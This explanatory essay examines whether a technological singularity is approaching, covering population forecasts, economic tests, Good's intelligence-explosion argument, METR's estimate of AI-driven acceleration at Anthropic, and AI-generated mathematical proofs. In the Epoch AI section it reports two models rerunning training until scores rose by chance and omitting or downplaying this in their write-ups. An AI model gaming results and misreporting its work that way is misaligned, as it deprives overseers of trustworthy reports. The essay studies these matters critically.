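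The formula fit the estimates well, with a typical gap of about 7 percent over almost two thousand years. The date also seemed to become more certain as it came closer. The three calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted it to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They thought they could predict it to within about ten.

For a long time, the population ran ahead of the formula. Umpleby, who followed the debate, published an update in 1987 titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found this still true in 1994, halfway between the original article and doomsday. Population then fell behind quickly. *End of the world in 2026?* dates the divergence to around 2000, when the formula gave 6.9 billion people and the actual population was about 6.1 billion. In 2020 the formula gave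 27 billion, while the actual population was below 8 billion. On 13 November 2026 the world had about 8.3 billion people.

Population growth fell behind the formula much earlier than total population did. The formula required growth of about 1.7 percent a year in 1970, 2.1 percent in 1980 and 3 percent in 1994. Actual growth peaked at a little over 2 percent in the late 1960s and then declined, falling below the required rate by the late 1970s. The total stayed ahead for almost two more decades only because of the lead it had built up. The growth rate is therefore a better test than the total of whether a hyperbolic trend is continuing.

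No one could have predicted from two thousand years of data that people would choose to have fewer children. Von Foerster and colleagues, writing partly in jest, had recommended some mechanism for bringing the average family down to just over two children. Families have since come close to that size, in most countries without compulsion. The increasingly precise date showed where the formula would become infinite, not whether real growth would keep following it. Since no real population or computer can be infinite, a good hyperbolic fit implies that something will slow growth before that date, but it doesn't identify the cause.

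### A limit without an infinity

Kurzweil likes to show how exponential growth surprises people with a story about the inventor of chess, who asked the emperor of China for one grain of rice on the first square of the board, two on the second, four on the third and so on. The first half of the board takes about 4 billion grains, the yield of one large field. The whole board takes 18 million trillion, which Kurzweil calculates would need paddies covering twice the surface of the earth.

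The chessboard story also shows how a smooth curve can lead to a definite breaking point. The number of grains doubles at every square, but an emperor with a billion grains runs out on square 30. An emperor with a thousand times more lasts until square 40. The breaking point depends on both the doubling and the size of the emperor's supply.

The keep-pace definition can work in the same way. Suppose, using invented figures, that technology produces one important change a year, that this number doubles every decade, and that people can absorb at most 20 changes a year. After t years there are 2^(t/10) changes a year, which reaches 20 after about 43 years. Until then people absorb every change. Ten years later there are 40 changes a year, people absorb half of them, and the backlog grows by 20 a year. The growth curve is smooth throughout, but around year 43 people go from keeping up to falling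 behind.

In this version, the definition doesn't require acceleration. If the number of changes per year rose by one each year, it would reach 20 after 19 years, sooner than in the exponential case. Acceleration matters because it makes the date less sensitive to the limit. If people could absorb 200 changes a year instead of 20, exponential growth would reach the limit 33 years later, while the steady increase would take another 180 years.

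The definition requires people's capacity to grow more slowly than the number of changes. If capacity doubled every twenty years through better education and tools, the number of changes would overtake it in year 86 instead of year 43. If it doubled every ten years, the number of changes would never overtake it. Kurzweil expects enhanced people to keep pace in this way, which is why he says that only unenhanced humans fall behind.

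To turn the illustration into a forecast, someone would have to decide what counts as one change, since a new phone and a new vaccine make very different demands on people. They would also have to measure capacity separately for understanding, prediction, control and contribution, and say whether it belongs to an individual, a profession or a whole society. Members of a profession can divide the reading among themselves, so their collective limit may be far higher than any one person's. Hanson objects that there have always been more ideas than anyone could put into practice, so a backlog alone proves nothing. The useful evidence would be a backlog that keeps growing after people have reorganised to deal with it.

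Medicine might be a good place to test this. A researcher could count the findings each year that ought to change how doctors treat patients, and measure how long those changes take to reach ordinary clinics. If the delay grew despite better search tools and more specialists, that would suggest doctors were near a limit, while a steady delay would suggest their capacity was growing too. Either result would apply only to doctors, not to humanity as a whole.

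### Counting the changes

Lists of historical milestones are the closest thing to a count that exists, and Kurzweil relies on them. In his 2005 book he plots fifteen lists of major events, from the beginnings of life to modern computing, and finds that the gaps between events shrink steadily towards the present. The physicist Theodore Modis had compiled much of this data for a 2002 article, but he thought the milestones fitted an S-curve, that change was then about as fast as it would ever be, and that future milestones would be further apart. In 2006 he reviewed Kurzweil's book under the title "The Singularity Myth", arguing that exponential growth in nature always turns out to be the first part of an S-curve.

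Kurzweil accepts that any single technology follows an S-curve, but argues that when one approach nears its limit, engineers turn to another, so successive S-curves add up to continuing exponential growth. In computing he counts four such changes, from electromechanical machines to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. His argument is reasonable for computing, where the record is long and the unit of measurement is clear. It is weaker for technology as a whole, because Modis's S-curve and Kurzweil's exponential look much the same until well after growth on the S-curve starts to slow.

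A more basic problem is that people remember recent events in more detail. Suppose a historian picks milestones from 100,000, 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 10 years ago. The gaps between them shrink tenfold each time, which looks like acceleration. But a historian in 1800 who chose events at the same distances would have found the same acceleration, converging on 1800. Kurzweil replies that his fifteen lists come from different compilers and show the same trend. Their agreement makes it less likely that one person's taste produced the result, but the compilers all looked back from about the same date, so they could share the bias toward recent events.

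Jonathan Huebner, a physicist at the US Naval Air Warfare Center, used a longer list and got the opposite result. In 2005 he took about 7,200 events from a reference book on the history of science and technology and divided the number in each period by the world's population. By this measure, innovation per person had peaked in 1873 and was falling back towards the level of the Dark Ages. Kurzweil told *New Scientist* that the list was arbitrary and no basis for measuring innovation.

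The complaint is fair, but it also applies to shorter lists. Huebner's division by population measures how inventive the average person is, whereas keeping pace depends on how many inventions the average person has to deal with. The world's population grew about fivefold between 1873 and 2005, so the total rate of invention could have kept rising while the rate per person fell.

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves objected to the forecast on other grounds in 2011. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* summarises their argument. Human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and to get the software, researchers must understand the brain in detail, copy it somehow, or build an equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought that science would have to accelerate massively for researchers to understand the brain by 2045, but they expected it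 to slow down because of what they called the complexity brake. Kling's *The Complexity Brake* quotes them as saying that the deeper researchers go into natural systems, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more they have to complicate their theories.

In the growth equations, the brake pushes the exponent a below 1. Suppose each advance makes the next one harder, so that dx/dt is proportional to the square root of x. With the same starting point and k = 0.05, x reaches only about 12 after 100 years, compared with 148 for exponential growth. The amount added each year still rises, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

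In *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen had apparently not read the 2005 book, since Allen cited only the 2001 essay. Kurzweil replied more fully in a later book, arguing that the brain should be easier to understand than Allen and Greaves supposed, because it grows from a genome that contains only about 25 million bytes of information and repeats certain basic pattern-recognising circuits perhaps 300 million times. The science writer Matt Ridley summarises this reply and finds it persuasive.

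The repetition helps, but a short recipe can still produce something hard to understand, as Hillis found with his sorting program. Kurzweil's favourite precedent, the Human Genome Project, has a similar weakness. Critics had said the project would take thousands of years at the speeds available when it began, and it finished in under fifteen. The acceleration was in reading the genome's letters, though, and working out what they do has been much slower.

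Both sides expected the brain to be the main source of AI's software, but engineers took the third route and trained large artificial networks on text and other data, without a detailed theory of the brain or of what the networks had learned. In January 2026, the Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* reported that some of the foundation's scholars thought systems such as the coding agent Claude Code already met looser definitions of general intelligence. The complexity brake may well have slowed neuroscience, but it did not hold back AI the way Allen and Greaves expected.

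### The economic tests

Economists use prices to weigh one change against another, so they don't have to count milestones. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), the Yale economist William Nordhaus defines a singularity as the time when economic growth passes 20 percent a year, a rate at which an economy doubles in less than four years. He was therefore testing whether growth would cross a finite threshold, not whether it would become infinite.

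He points out that cheap computing does not automatically produce such growth. The cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53 percent a year from 1940 to 2012, but people still need physical goods such as food, and most production still needs labour, energy and materials. Such growth depends on whether information can replace these other things.

Suppose a household spends $50 on information and $50 on handicrafts, and the price of information halves. If the household raises its spending on information to $60, and raises it again each time the price falls, information will come to dominate its budget, and its consumption growth will approach the very fast growth of the information sector. If its spending on information instead falls to $40 and keeps falling with the price, handicrafts will dominate, and further progress in computing will matter less and less. The same reasoning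 applies to businesses choosing between computers and workers.

Nordhaus derived seven tests from this and applied them to American data. Five were negative. For example, productivity growth, after allowing for both labour and capital, averaged 1.3 percent a year from 1949 to 2014 and showed no sign of speeding up. Two were positive, since capital's share of national income and information capital's share of all capital were both rising, though slowly. In his model, growth passes 20 percent when capital receives about 80 percent of income, which at the post-2000 pace would happen around 2100, give or take twenty years. In the published version (2021), Nordhaus still concluded that the singularity was not near.

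The most recent follow-up is Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026). It keeps three of the six tests in Nordhaus's published article and adds nine, including interest rates and electricity generation. For each of the twelve, the researchers use data up to 2019 to simulate the range of values they would expect if nothing unusual were happening. A recent figure in the top fifth of that range counts as mild evidence of a transformation, and one in the top twentieth counts as strong evidence.

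As of 1 July 2026, two indicators gave strong evidence: capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets. Four gave mild evidence, and six were neutral, including output growth and both measures of productivity. The researchers saw "no decisive evidence of transformation at present".

Even the two strong results are less dramatic than they sound. The method compares recent values with the 2010 level, so a trend that merely continues long enough will eventually count as strong evidence. The researchers note that both shares are continuing their historical rise. The same kinds of share also passed Nordhaus's tests in 2015, when he projected that they would take most of a century to matter.

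Productivity is the indicator to watch, because its growth would eventually have to accelerate in an economy near a singularity. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford lab, put American productivity growth in 2025 at about 2.7 percent, nearly twice the average of the previous decade. He thought that earlier investment in AI was starting to pay off, but cautioned that confirming a trend would take several more periods of sustained growth. The lab's July update still found no break in labour productivity. If growth of 2.7 percent lasted, output per hour would double in 26 years instead of 50, which would greatly improve living standards but still be far from Nordhaus's threshold.

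These tests are weak evidence of whether people can follow what is happening. An economy that doubled every four years would probably bewilder most people, but slow growth wouldn't ensure that they understood. Machines could do research that nobody understands, and growth would still look ordinary for decades if builders, hospitals and regulators took that long to use the results.

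## Does self-improving AI trigger the singularity?

Self-improving AI would cause runaway progress only if each improvement made the next one come sooner. I. J. Good assumed this in his 1965 argument, which most later versions repeat. Evidence from 2026 suggests that AI has already sped up AI research considerably, at least at one leading company, but it doesn't show whether the speed-up will keep growing.

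### Good's argument

Good, who had worked on codebreaking with Turing during the Second World War, presented his idea in talks in October 1962 and January 1963. By his own note, which flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* reproduces, he finished the paper in May 1964. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, spends much of his effort on how the brain might store meanings and memories, since he thought a designer would need to know. The part that became famous takes up a few sentences. Set out in steps, with two that Good left unstated, it goes like this:

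1. An ultraintelligent machine can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. This is Good's definition.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. It will do so, and the machines it designs will design better ones in turn. (Unstated.)
5. Each round will come sooner than the last, or bring a larger improvement. (Unstated.)
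6. So there will be an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind.

Good infers from the claim that an ultraintelligent machine "could design even better machines" that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. But if each machine took ten years to design a successor that was 1 percent better, the first four steps would all hold, and after a century the machines would be only about 10 percent better. The explosion depends on step 5, which the definition of an ultraintelligent machine doesn't guarantee. IEET's *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* notes that Good's notion had more to do with how an explosion begins, which may be why he didn't discuss its speed.

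Step 3 has a smaller gap. A machine could outperform any single engineer but still be less capable than the several thousand engineers who built it. If the machine is a program and its owners have enough computers, they can close this gap by running thousands of copies.

Good thought someone would probably build such a machine in the twentieth century. He called it the last invention people would need to make, as long as it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. His date was wrong, but that doesn't count against his argument, which is about what would happen after the machine was built.

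### Cause or late stage?

For Good, self-improvement is the whole event. Without machines that design machines, his paper has no explosion in it.

Vinge also makes self-improvement central. In his 1993 paper, he calls the "intellectual runaway" the essence of the Singularity, though only one of his four routes to it begins with a separate artificial mind.

For Kurzweil, self-improving AI only continues an acceleration that is already under way.

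The difference matters if some technology stalls. If chips had stopped improving in 2010, Kurzweil's calculation for 2045 would have failed. Salamon (2011), then at the Singularity Institute, argued that the case for an intelligence explosion doesn't depend on Moore's law continuing or on any particular model of technological change. If existing chips were fast enough, better software alone could start one. The popular definition combines Good's cause with Kurzweil's effect, so it depends on Good's missing step being true.

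### Chalmers and the missing step

The philosopher David Chalmers tried to supply that step in "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis" (2010). He uses "AI" for a machine at the human level, "AI+" for one beyond it, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. He argues that there will be AI within centuries, that AI will lead to AI+ within decades, and that AI+ will lead to AI++. He makes an exception in all three claims for "defeaters", such as a war or a decision not to build the machines.

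The second claim depends on people reaching AI by a method they can extend. Having children produces human-level intelligence, but parents can't adjust the process to produce something more intelligent. Programmers, however, can usually improve a working program.

The third claim depends on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a machine is 10 percent more intelligent than its designers, it can design one 10 percent more intelligent than itself. Twenty-five such rounds would multiply the original intelligence by more than ten, though it is unclear what that would mean in practice.

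Chalmers thought the thesis was, if anything, cautious. He observed that Turing was only modestly more able than an average person in absolute terms, but Turing helped design the computer and the average person designed nothing important. This shows that a small advantage can have large effects when a field is young and the right idea is within reach. It is poor evidence about the twentieth round of self-improvement, when earlier machines have already found the ideas within reach.

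David Thorstad, another philosopher, made this kind of objection in "Against the Singularity Hypothesis" (2024). He argues that sustained, accelerating growth in intelligence is an extraordinary claim that requires strong evidence, and that Chalmers's thesis lacks it. Good ideas become harder to find, one slow part of a process can hold back all the others, and physical limits eventually constrain growth. In fields such as chess and weather prediction, exponential growth in computing power has produced only linear gains in performance.

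The last objection partly depends on the choice of scale. Chess players measure strength in Elo points, and every extra 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds by ten. A program that gains 400 points a decade therefore improves linearly in points but exponentially in odds. Neither is obviously the right measure of intelligence, and Chalmers's argument has the same problem, because his 10 percent figure also depends on how intelligence is measured.

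Thorstad could draw on unusually good data for the claim about ideas. In "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb compared growth in research effort with growth in results across a range of industries. Doubling the density of a computer chip took more than eighteen times as many researchers by the 2010s as in the early 1970s. They found the same pattern in crops and medicine. Across the American economy, the productivity of research halved about every thirteen years, and growth continued only because firms and governments kept hiring more researchers.

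This establishes that ideas get harder to find. It doesn't rule out a runaway, because self-improving AI would also supply more and better researchers. The outcome depends on whether research capacity grows faster than the difficulty of finding new ideas.

### When research pays for itself

This can be stated in terms of software efficiency, without measuring intelligence. Software is twice as efficient if it gets the same result from half as much computing power, which lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on a fixed stock of chips. If AIs do all the research, progress speeds up when efficiency more than doubles each time the total research ever done on the problem doubles, and slows down when efficiency less than doubles.

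To see why, suppose a field has accumulated 100 units of research and its AIs do 100 units a year. For simplicity, assume they switch to better software only when the total doubles. The first doubling, from 100 units to 200, takes a year. The next requires 200 more units, so it takes another year if there are now twice as many AIs, and less time if there are more than that.

| Doubling of total research | Efficiency triples each time | Efficiency doubles each time | Efficiency rises by half each time |
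|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 8 months | 12 months | 16 months |
| Third | 5.3 months | 12 months | 21 months |
| Fourth | 3.6 months | 12 months | 28 months |
| Fifth | 2.4 months | 12 months | 38 months |
| Efficiency after five | 243 times, in 2.6 years | 32 times, in 5 years | 7.6 times, in 9.6 years |

In the first case, the doubling times add up to no more than three years however many doublings there are, which is hyperbolic growth. In the last case, each doubling takes a third longer than the one before, so the loop slows but never quite stops. A more than sevenfold gain in a decade, without new chips, would still be worth having. Hanson's engineer, who makes herself 1 percent smarter in every round, faces the same three possibilities.

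In the figures from Bloom and colleagues, chip density doubled about twenty times from the early 1970s to the 2010s while research effort doubled about four times. Density therefore doubled roughly five times for each doubling of effort, far more than a runaway requires. (These figures are for yearly effort, but total effort grows at about the same rate when yearly effort grows steadily for decades.) For the American economy as a whole, research effort rose more than twentyfold after the 1930s while productivity rose perhaps three- or fourfold, so each doubling of effort produced less than half a doubling of productivity.

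Ideas got harder to find in both cases, but only the economy as a whole fell short of the condition. Chip progress didn't run away either, because it depended on a limited supply of human researchers, and better chips didn't increase that supply.

### Estimates for AI software

Researchers at Forethought, a small institute in Oxford, have tried to estimate the returns for AI. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes three feedback loops: AI could improve AI software, chip technology, or chip production. The software loop could run fastest because it doesn't require building factories.

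Eth and Davidson argue in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (2025) that the returns to software research could be high enough to overcome the growing difficulty of finding improvements. Davidson's central estimate is that efficiency doubles 1.2 times for each doubling of cumulative research, and he treats anything from 0.4 to 3.6 as plausible. A doubling of research would then multiply efficiency by about 2.3, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 12. Within that range, progress could either accelerate or fade out.

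With a figure just above the threshold, an explosion could still take years. At a factor of 2.3, each doubling in the table would take 87 percent as long as the one before, and the whole series would last almost eight years. The starting pace matters about as much as whether the returns pass the threshold. If the first doubling took a month instead of a year, the series would last almost eight months.

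The series also can't go on forever, because software can only become so efficient. Allowing for this, Davidson estimates about a 60 percent chance that, once AI does all the research, an explosion would compress more than three years of progress at recent rates into less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance that it would compress more than ten years into one. He doesn't put much faith in the exact numbers, rightly, given how wide the range of returns is. But both outcomes are more specific than Good's "explosion", and either could turn out to be wrong.

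### Computing power and experiments

The table assumes that twice as many AI researchers do twice as much research. But AI research depends on experiments, and experiments need chips. A thousand new researchers with no extra computing power would spend much of their time waiting to run experiments.

Suppose researchers and computing power for experiments matter equally, so that research speed is the square root of their product. In the first column of the table, efficiency triples, which triples the number of AI researchers. With the same chips for experiments, research becomes about 1.7 times as fast (the square root of three). The second doubling then takes 14 months instead of 8, and the third takes 16. Progress now slows instead of accelerating, even though the returns to research haven't changed.

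Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have historically also reduced the compute that experiments need. If the threefold gain also let the AIs run three times as many experiments on the same chips, research would be three times as fast and the runaway would return. I find this convincing only for experiments of a fixed size. Some improvements to large models don't show up in small ones, so researchers have to test them at close to full scale, and those tests grow as the largest models do.

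Training also limits how fast runaway self-improvement could go, because training a new system from scratch takes months, and better software doesn't help until someone has trained a system with it. A company could shorten this delay by using part of each gain in efficiency to train faster. If software becomes ten times as efficient, a training run that took 100 days could yield an equally capable system in 10 days, a better one in 100, or something in between.

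### How much faster did Anthropic get?

The best evidence on whether AI is speeding up AI research comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, a METR team examined Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the team's size at the equivalent of two and a half full-time people. The team interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and reviewed data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI inside the company.

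METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public measurement, an index that combines scores on many tests, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the tests gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3.

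The figure fell to 1.4 when models from all developers were included. According to Bot Mutiny, METR thought this might be because earlier scores understated the ability of Anthropic's models, which would exaggerate their later rise, or because other companies tune their models more closely to the tests.

AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. The report omits an important limit, which is that much of research, unlike a well-specified task, has no clear right answer.

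METR's case that AI caused the speedup is weaker than its case that progress sped up. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, and that other factors had mattered more in late 2025. On a simple reading, progress without AI help would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before. But nobody ran a controlled experiment, and readers can't check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" to avoid helping its competitors.

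The finding surprised people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recalls that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who studies such forecasts, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz also considers whether progress jumped once and then continued at the old rate. He thinks Anthropic's unreleased models, which METR included, rule this out, although the scores of the company's public models fit a single jump at Claude Mythos.

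### Does the speed-up compound?

Runaway progress has to keep getting faster, and only the first column of the table shows that. A single doubling of pace isn't enough, since a company could adopt a very useful tool, work twice as fast from then on, and never speed up again.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that even a steady doubling implies a rapidly growing contribution from AI. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and had not seen the redacted evidence. She reasons that overall progress comes from better software and from more computing power for training. If each supplied half of the earlier progress, and computing power kept growing at the same rate, software would have to improve three times as fast to double the total, though she allows for a range of two to three times.

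Software progress depends on researchers' work and on computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, research labour must rise by the square of the software speed-up, so a two- to threefold speed-up requires four to nine times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Allowing for this, Cotra estimates a labour gain of perhaps tenfold, as if each researcher did ten days' work in one. Anthropic staff informally put the gain at about twelvefold.

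The result is sensitive to the assumption of equal importance. If labour had a weight of 70 percent instead of 50, a threefold gain in software would require less than a fivefold gain in labour. Kwa (2026), also of METR, based another estimate on Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. He concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output, assuming that the new code was as good as the old and no wordier. He notes that some of his colleagues disagree.

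A tenfold gain is also hard to reconcile with how much of the work AI led over the summer. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. "Led" means Claude did most of a task from a broad prompt, under supervision. If Claude had done that 26 percent instantly and the rest had taken as long as before, the work as a whole would have gone only about 1.35 times as fast. For a tenfold gain, the other 74 percent, which people still led, must have sped up greatly too. Perhaps it did, and Claude's share may have grown by October. But I trust the doubling of progress more than the tenfold labour gain that Cotra derives from it.

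Her point about ideas still holds. If improvements get harder to find, the pace would fall back towards its old level with a fixed amount of AI help. If the pace stays doubled, the help is growing about fast enough to offset the difficulty. That looks like the middle column of the table, except that Anthropic was also adding chips and staff. Cotra's more alarming extrapolation, superintelligence within a year, requires the first column. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but the parts Anthropic redacted include the analysis of bottlenecks.

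Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this situation, which is met when AI has at least doubled the rate of progress or the company expects it to. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models of mid-July had already crossed an early warning threshold, though METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. In a securities filing in early November, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the main threshold. Based on METR's findings, Cotra thinks the company has already crossed the main threshold.

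### What the agents do at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (18 November 2026) estimates how often the company's agents finish a research task without human intervention. According to The Rundown AI, the success rate rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for tasks of four to eight hours.

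Researchers choose what to delegate, and their choices changed over those months, so some of the rise may come from better delegation. The effect could be large because success rates vary widely between kinds of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but only 25 percent of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models. An even mix of the two would give a 52 percent success rate. If researchers learned to delegate three checks for every coding task, the rate would rise to about 65 percent with no improvement in the agents.

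Success at tasks and the amount of work that agents do are also only inputs to progress. Agents' work averaged 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day in October, eleven times as much as before. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), from September, acknowledged that the overall pace would probably not keep up with figures like these, because AI research has many possible bottlenecks. At that point people still set the priorities and judged which ideas and results to pursue.

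The interviews in the November report give more direct evidence about a feedback loop. OpenAI's researchers looked at a sample of the ideas behind the model GPT-6 Astra and credited them to people. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped generate key insights about pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from data. So one generation of AI contributed ideas, as well as labour, to the next. Interviewees also complained about the agents' research judgment and about "AI slop". In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40 percent of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents, which gives a rough idea of how much they value the help.

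### Can AI do the research alone?

Both companies studied people and AI working together. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested whether AI could do a whole project by itself. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how the group asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a technique for post-training, the stage that refines a model after pretraining. Each model had 3,000 hours of graphics processor time and no internet access. Epoch AI used as its benchmark a method that people had recently published and neither model had seen, in which an AI teaches itself from its own mistakes.

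Neither model found anything comparable. On a generous assessment, Sol's method achieved 35 percent of the human method's improvement over a strong baseline, but it made training much slower. Over similar amounts of time, it achieved 15 percent, apparently by copying existing techniques. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

Both models also made their results look better than they were. When their ideas failed, they repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored higher by chance. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of a model in training). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them.

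In a feedback loop without people, mistaking a lucky score for an improvement would do more damage than a low success rate. A loop can still work when many ideas fail, as long as it discards them. If it keeps a useless change, the next round builds on an improvement that doesn't exist. A person can check every result, as Epoch's researchers did, but then the loop can run only as fast as that person checks.

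The human method was probably in the training data of newer models, which did better but still did not match it. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by reconstructing part of the method. Fable 5.1 tried to implement it but stopped after several bad results. Fable 5 fell short even when Epoch gave it the paper. Owen and Bye conclude that having ideas and carrying them out are both still bottlenecks.

The test covers one method and a modest budget, and the companies have stronger models that they haven't released. The test's result is also compatible with METR's finding, because an assistant that can't finish a project alone may still double the pace of people who can, by running their experiments and writing their code. Progress in such a team still depends on its human members, whose number and speed grow slowly. Good's intelligence explosion requires the AI to replace them, or at least to speed up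 everything they do.

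## Are people still keeping pace with technology in 2026?

People are keeping pace with technology in some ways but not in others. Mathematicians can confirm an AI's proof within a day but need far longer to understand it. For some new results, an AI supplied the main ideas. Forecasters can extend the trend in AI's abilities but have trouble measuring it. Engineers still fix dangerous software flaws in time, but governments write rules much more slowly than AI improves. Nearly all the clear cases come from mathematics and software, where a computer can check the answer.

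### Checking a proof and understanding it

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, posted a four-page note announcing that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Vinge had imagined someone waking up with such a proof and finding it obvious, but Maier (2026) points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that this one came with no paper to read. Alpöge released the proof only as code for Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument.

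In 1859, Bernhard Riemann hypothesized that all the interesting zeros of a certain function lie on one line. This matters because those zeros determine how far the prime numbers can stray from their expected frequency. For example, a standard formula predicts 78,628 primes below one million, and there are 78,498. If the hypothesis is true, the error at that point is at most about 550, and a similar limit applies to every larger number.

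Lean breaks a proof into tiny steps, and a small program called a kernel checks that each follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. This check requires no understanding of prime numbers. Within a day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof on four grounds in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that the code proved exactly that statement, and several separately written checkers had accepted the proof. Two of these checkers have been formally proved never to accept a false proof, assuming ordinary set theory.

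So people had to examine the statement closely but did not have to read the 17 million lines that led to it. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein ran another set of checks at the University of Waterloo. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that all 175,187 files passed and that the results depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

Checking a proof is different from understanding it, as an older example shows. In 1903 Frank Nelson Cole showed that 2^67 − 1 is not prime by multiplying 193,707,721 by 761,838,257,287. Anyone with an hour can repeat the multiplication and be certain of the result, but doing so doesn't show how Cole found the factors, or whether the next number of the same form has any. A kernel only accepts or rejects a proof, while someone who understands it knows which steps are essential, what would go wrong if an assumption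 changed, and where else the idea might be useful.

The code is hard to follow partly because of its length. Reading the original at ten seconds a line would take about 23 years of full-time work. On 25 November Luke Sernau, with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a compact version of about 76,000 lines, which would take a little over five weeks to read at the same speed. Rubinstein's checks of it finished the next day. Sernau also posted a "readable edition" four times as long as the compact one, which suggests that shortening a proof does not necessarily make it easier to follow.

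Rubinstein has also begun to explain the proof, with help from Claude, Codex and Gemini. By 22 November, two days after the announcement, his draft guide had 265 pages. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, an upper bound on a weighted sum over powers of primes, and two other estimates. It proves the two estimates from published theorems. It reduces the main inequality to thirteen further hypotheses in classical language but does not fully prove any of them, so human readers did not yet have an explanation of the core of the argument.

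By this measure, people are slower but coping. The Lean and Mathlib communities look forward to work that will "help explain the new ideas in this proof".

### The Fields medallists' complaint

Many mathematicians doubt that understanding will follow so naturally. On 8 September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The next day, a writer at the blog Computational Complexity (2026) called it an incredible accomplishment and added, "I'm still trying to understand what happened". On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, among the highest honours in mathematics, signed *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, a declaration published by Tao (2026).

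The medallists accept that AI can solve major problems, but they object that solving a problem is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. Solving a famous problem used to be a good sign of understanding because a person could hardly do it without a new insight. Other mathematicians would then spend years discussing and simplifying the solution, ideally until a student could learn it from a textbook. An AI company that wants a famous result can announce the answer and leave that work to others. The medallists fear that a rapid supply of true-or-false verdicts will "destroy fertile ground instead of breathing life into new ideas".

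Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, disagrees. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), he argues that what counts as mathematical understanding has always changed. He points to the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about the basic building blocks of symmetry. Its proof runs to thousands of pages from decades of work, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. He writes that it may take "a village of mathematicians" to interpret an AI's proof, and that this need not be a fault.

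Nguyen is right that a community can understand something that no single member understands. But people wrote the classification, and each author had to understand a portion to write it, so understanding grew along with the proof. Alpöge's Riemann proof arrived complete, and most of the work of understanding it began afterwards.

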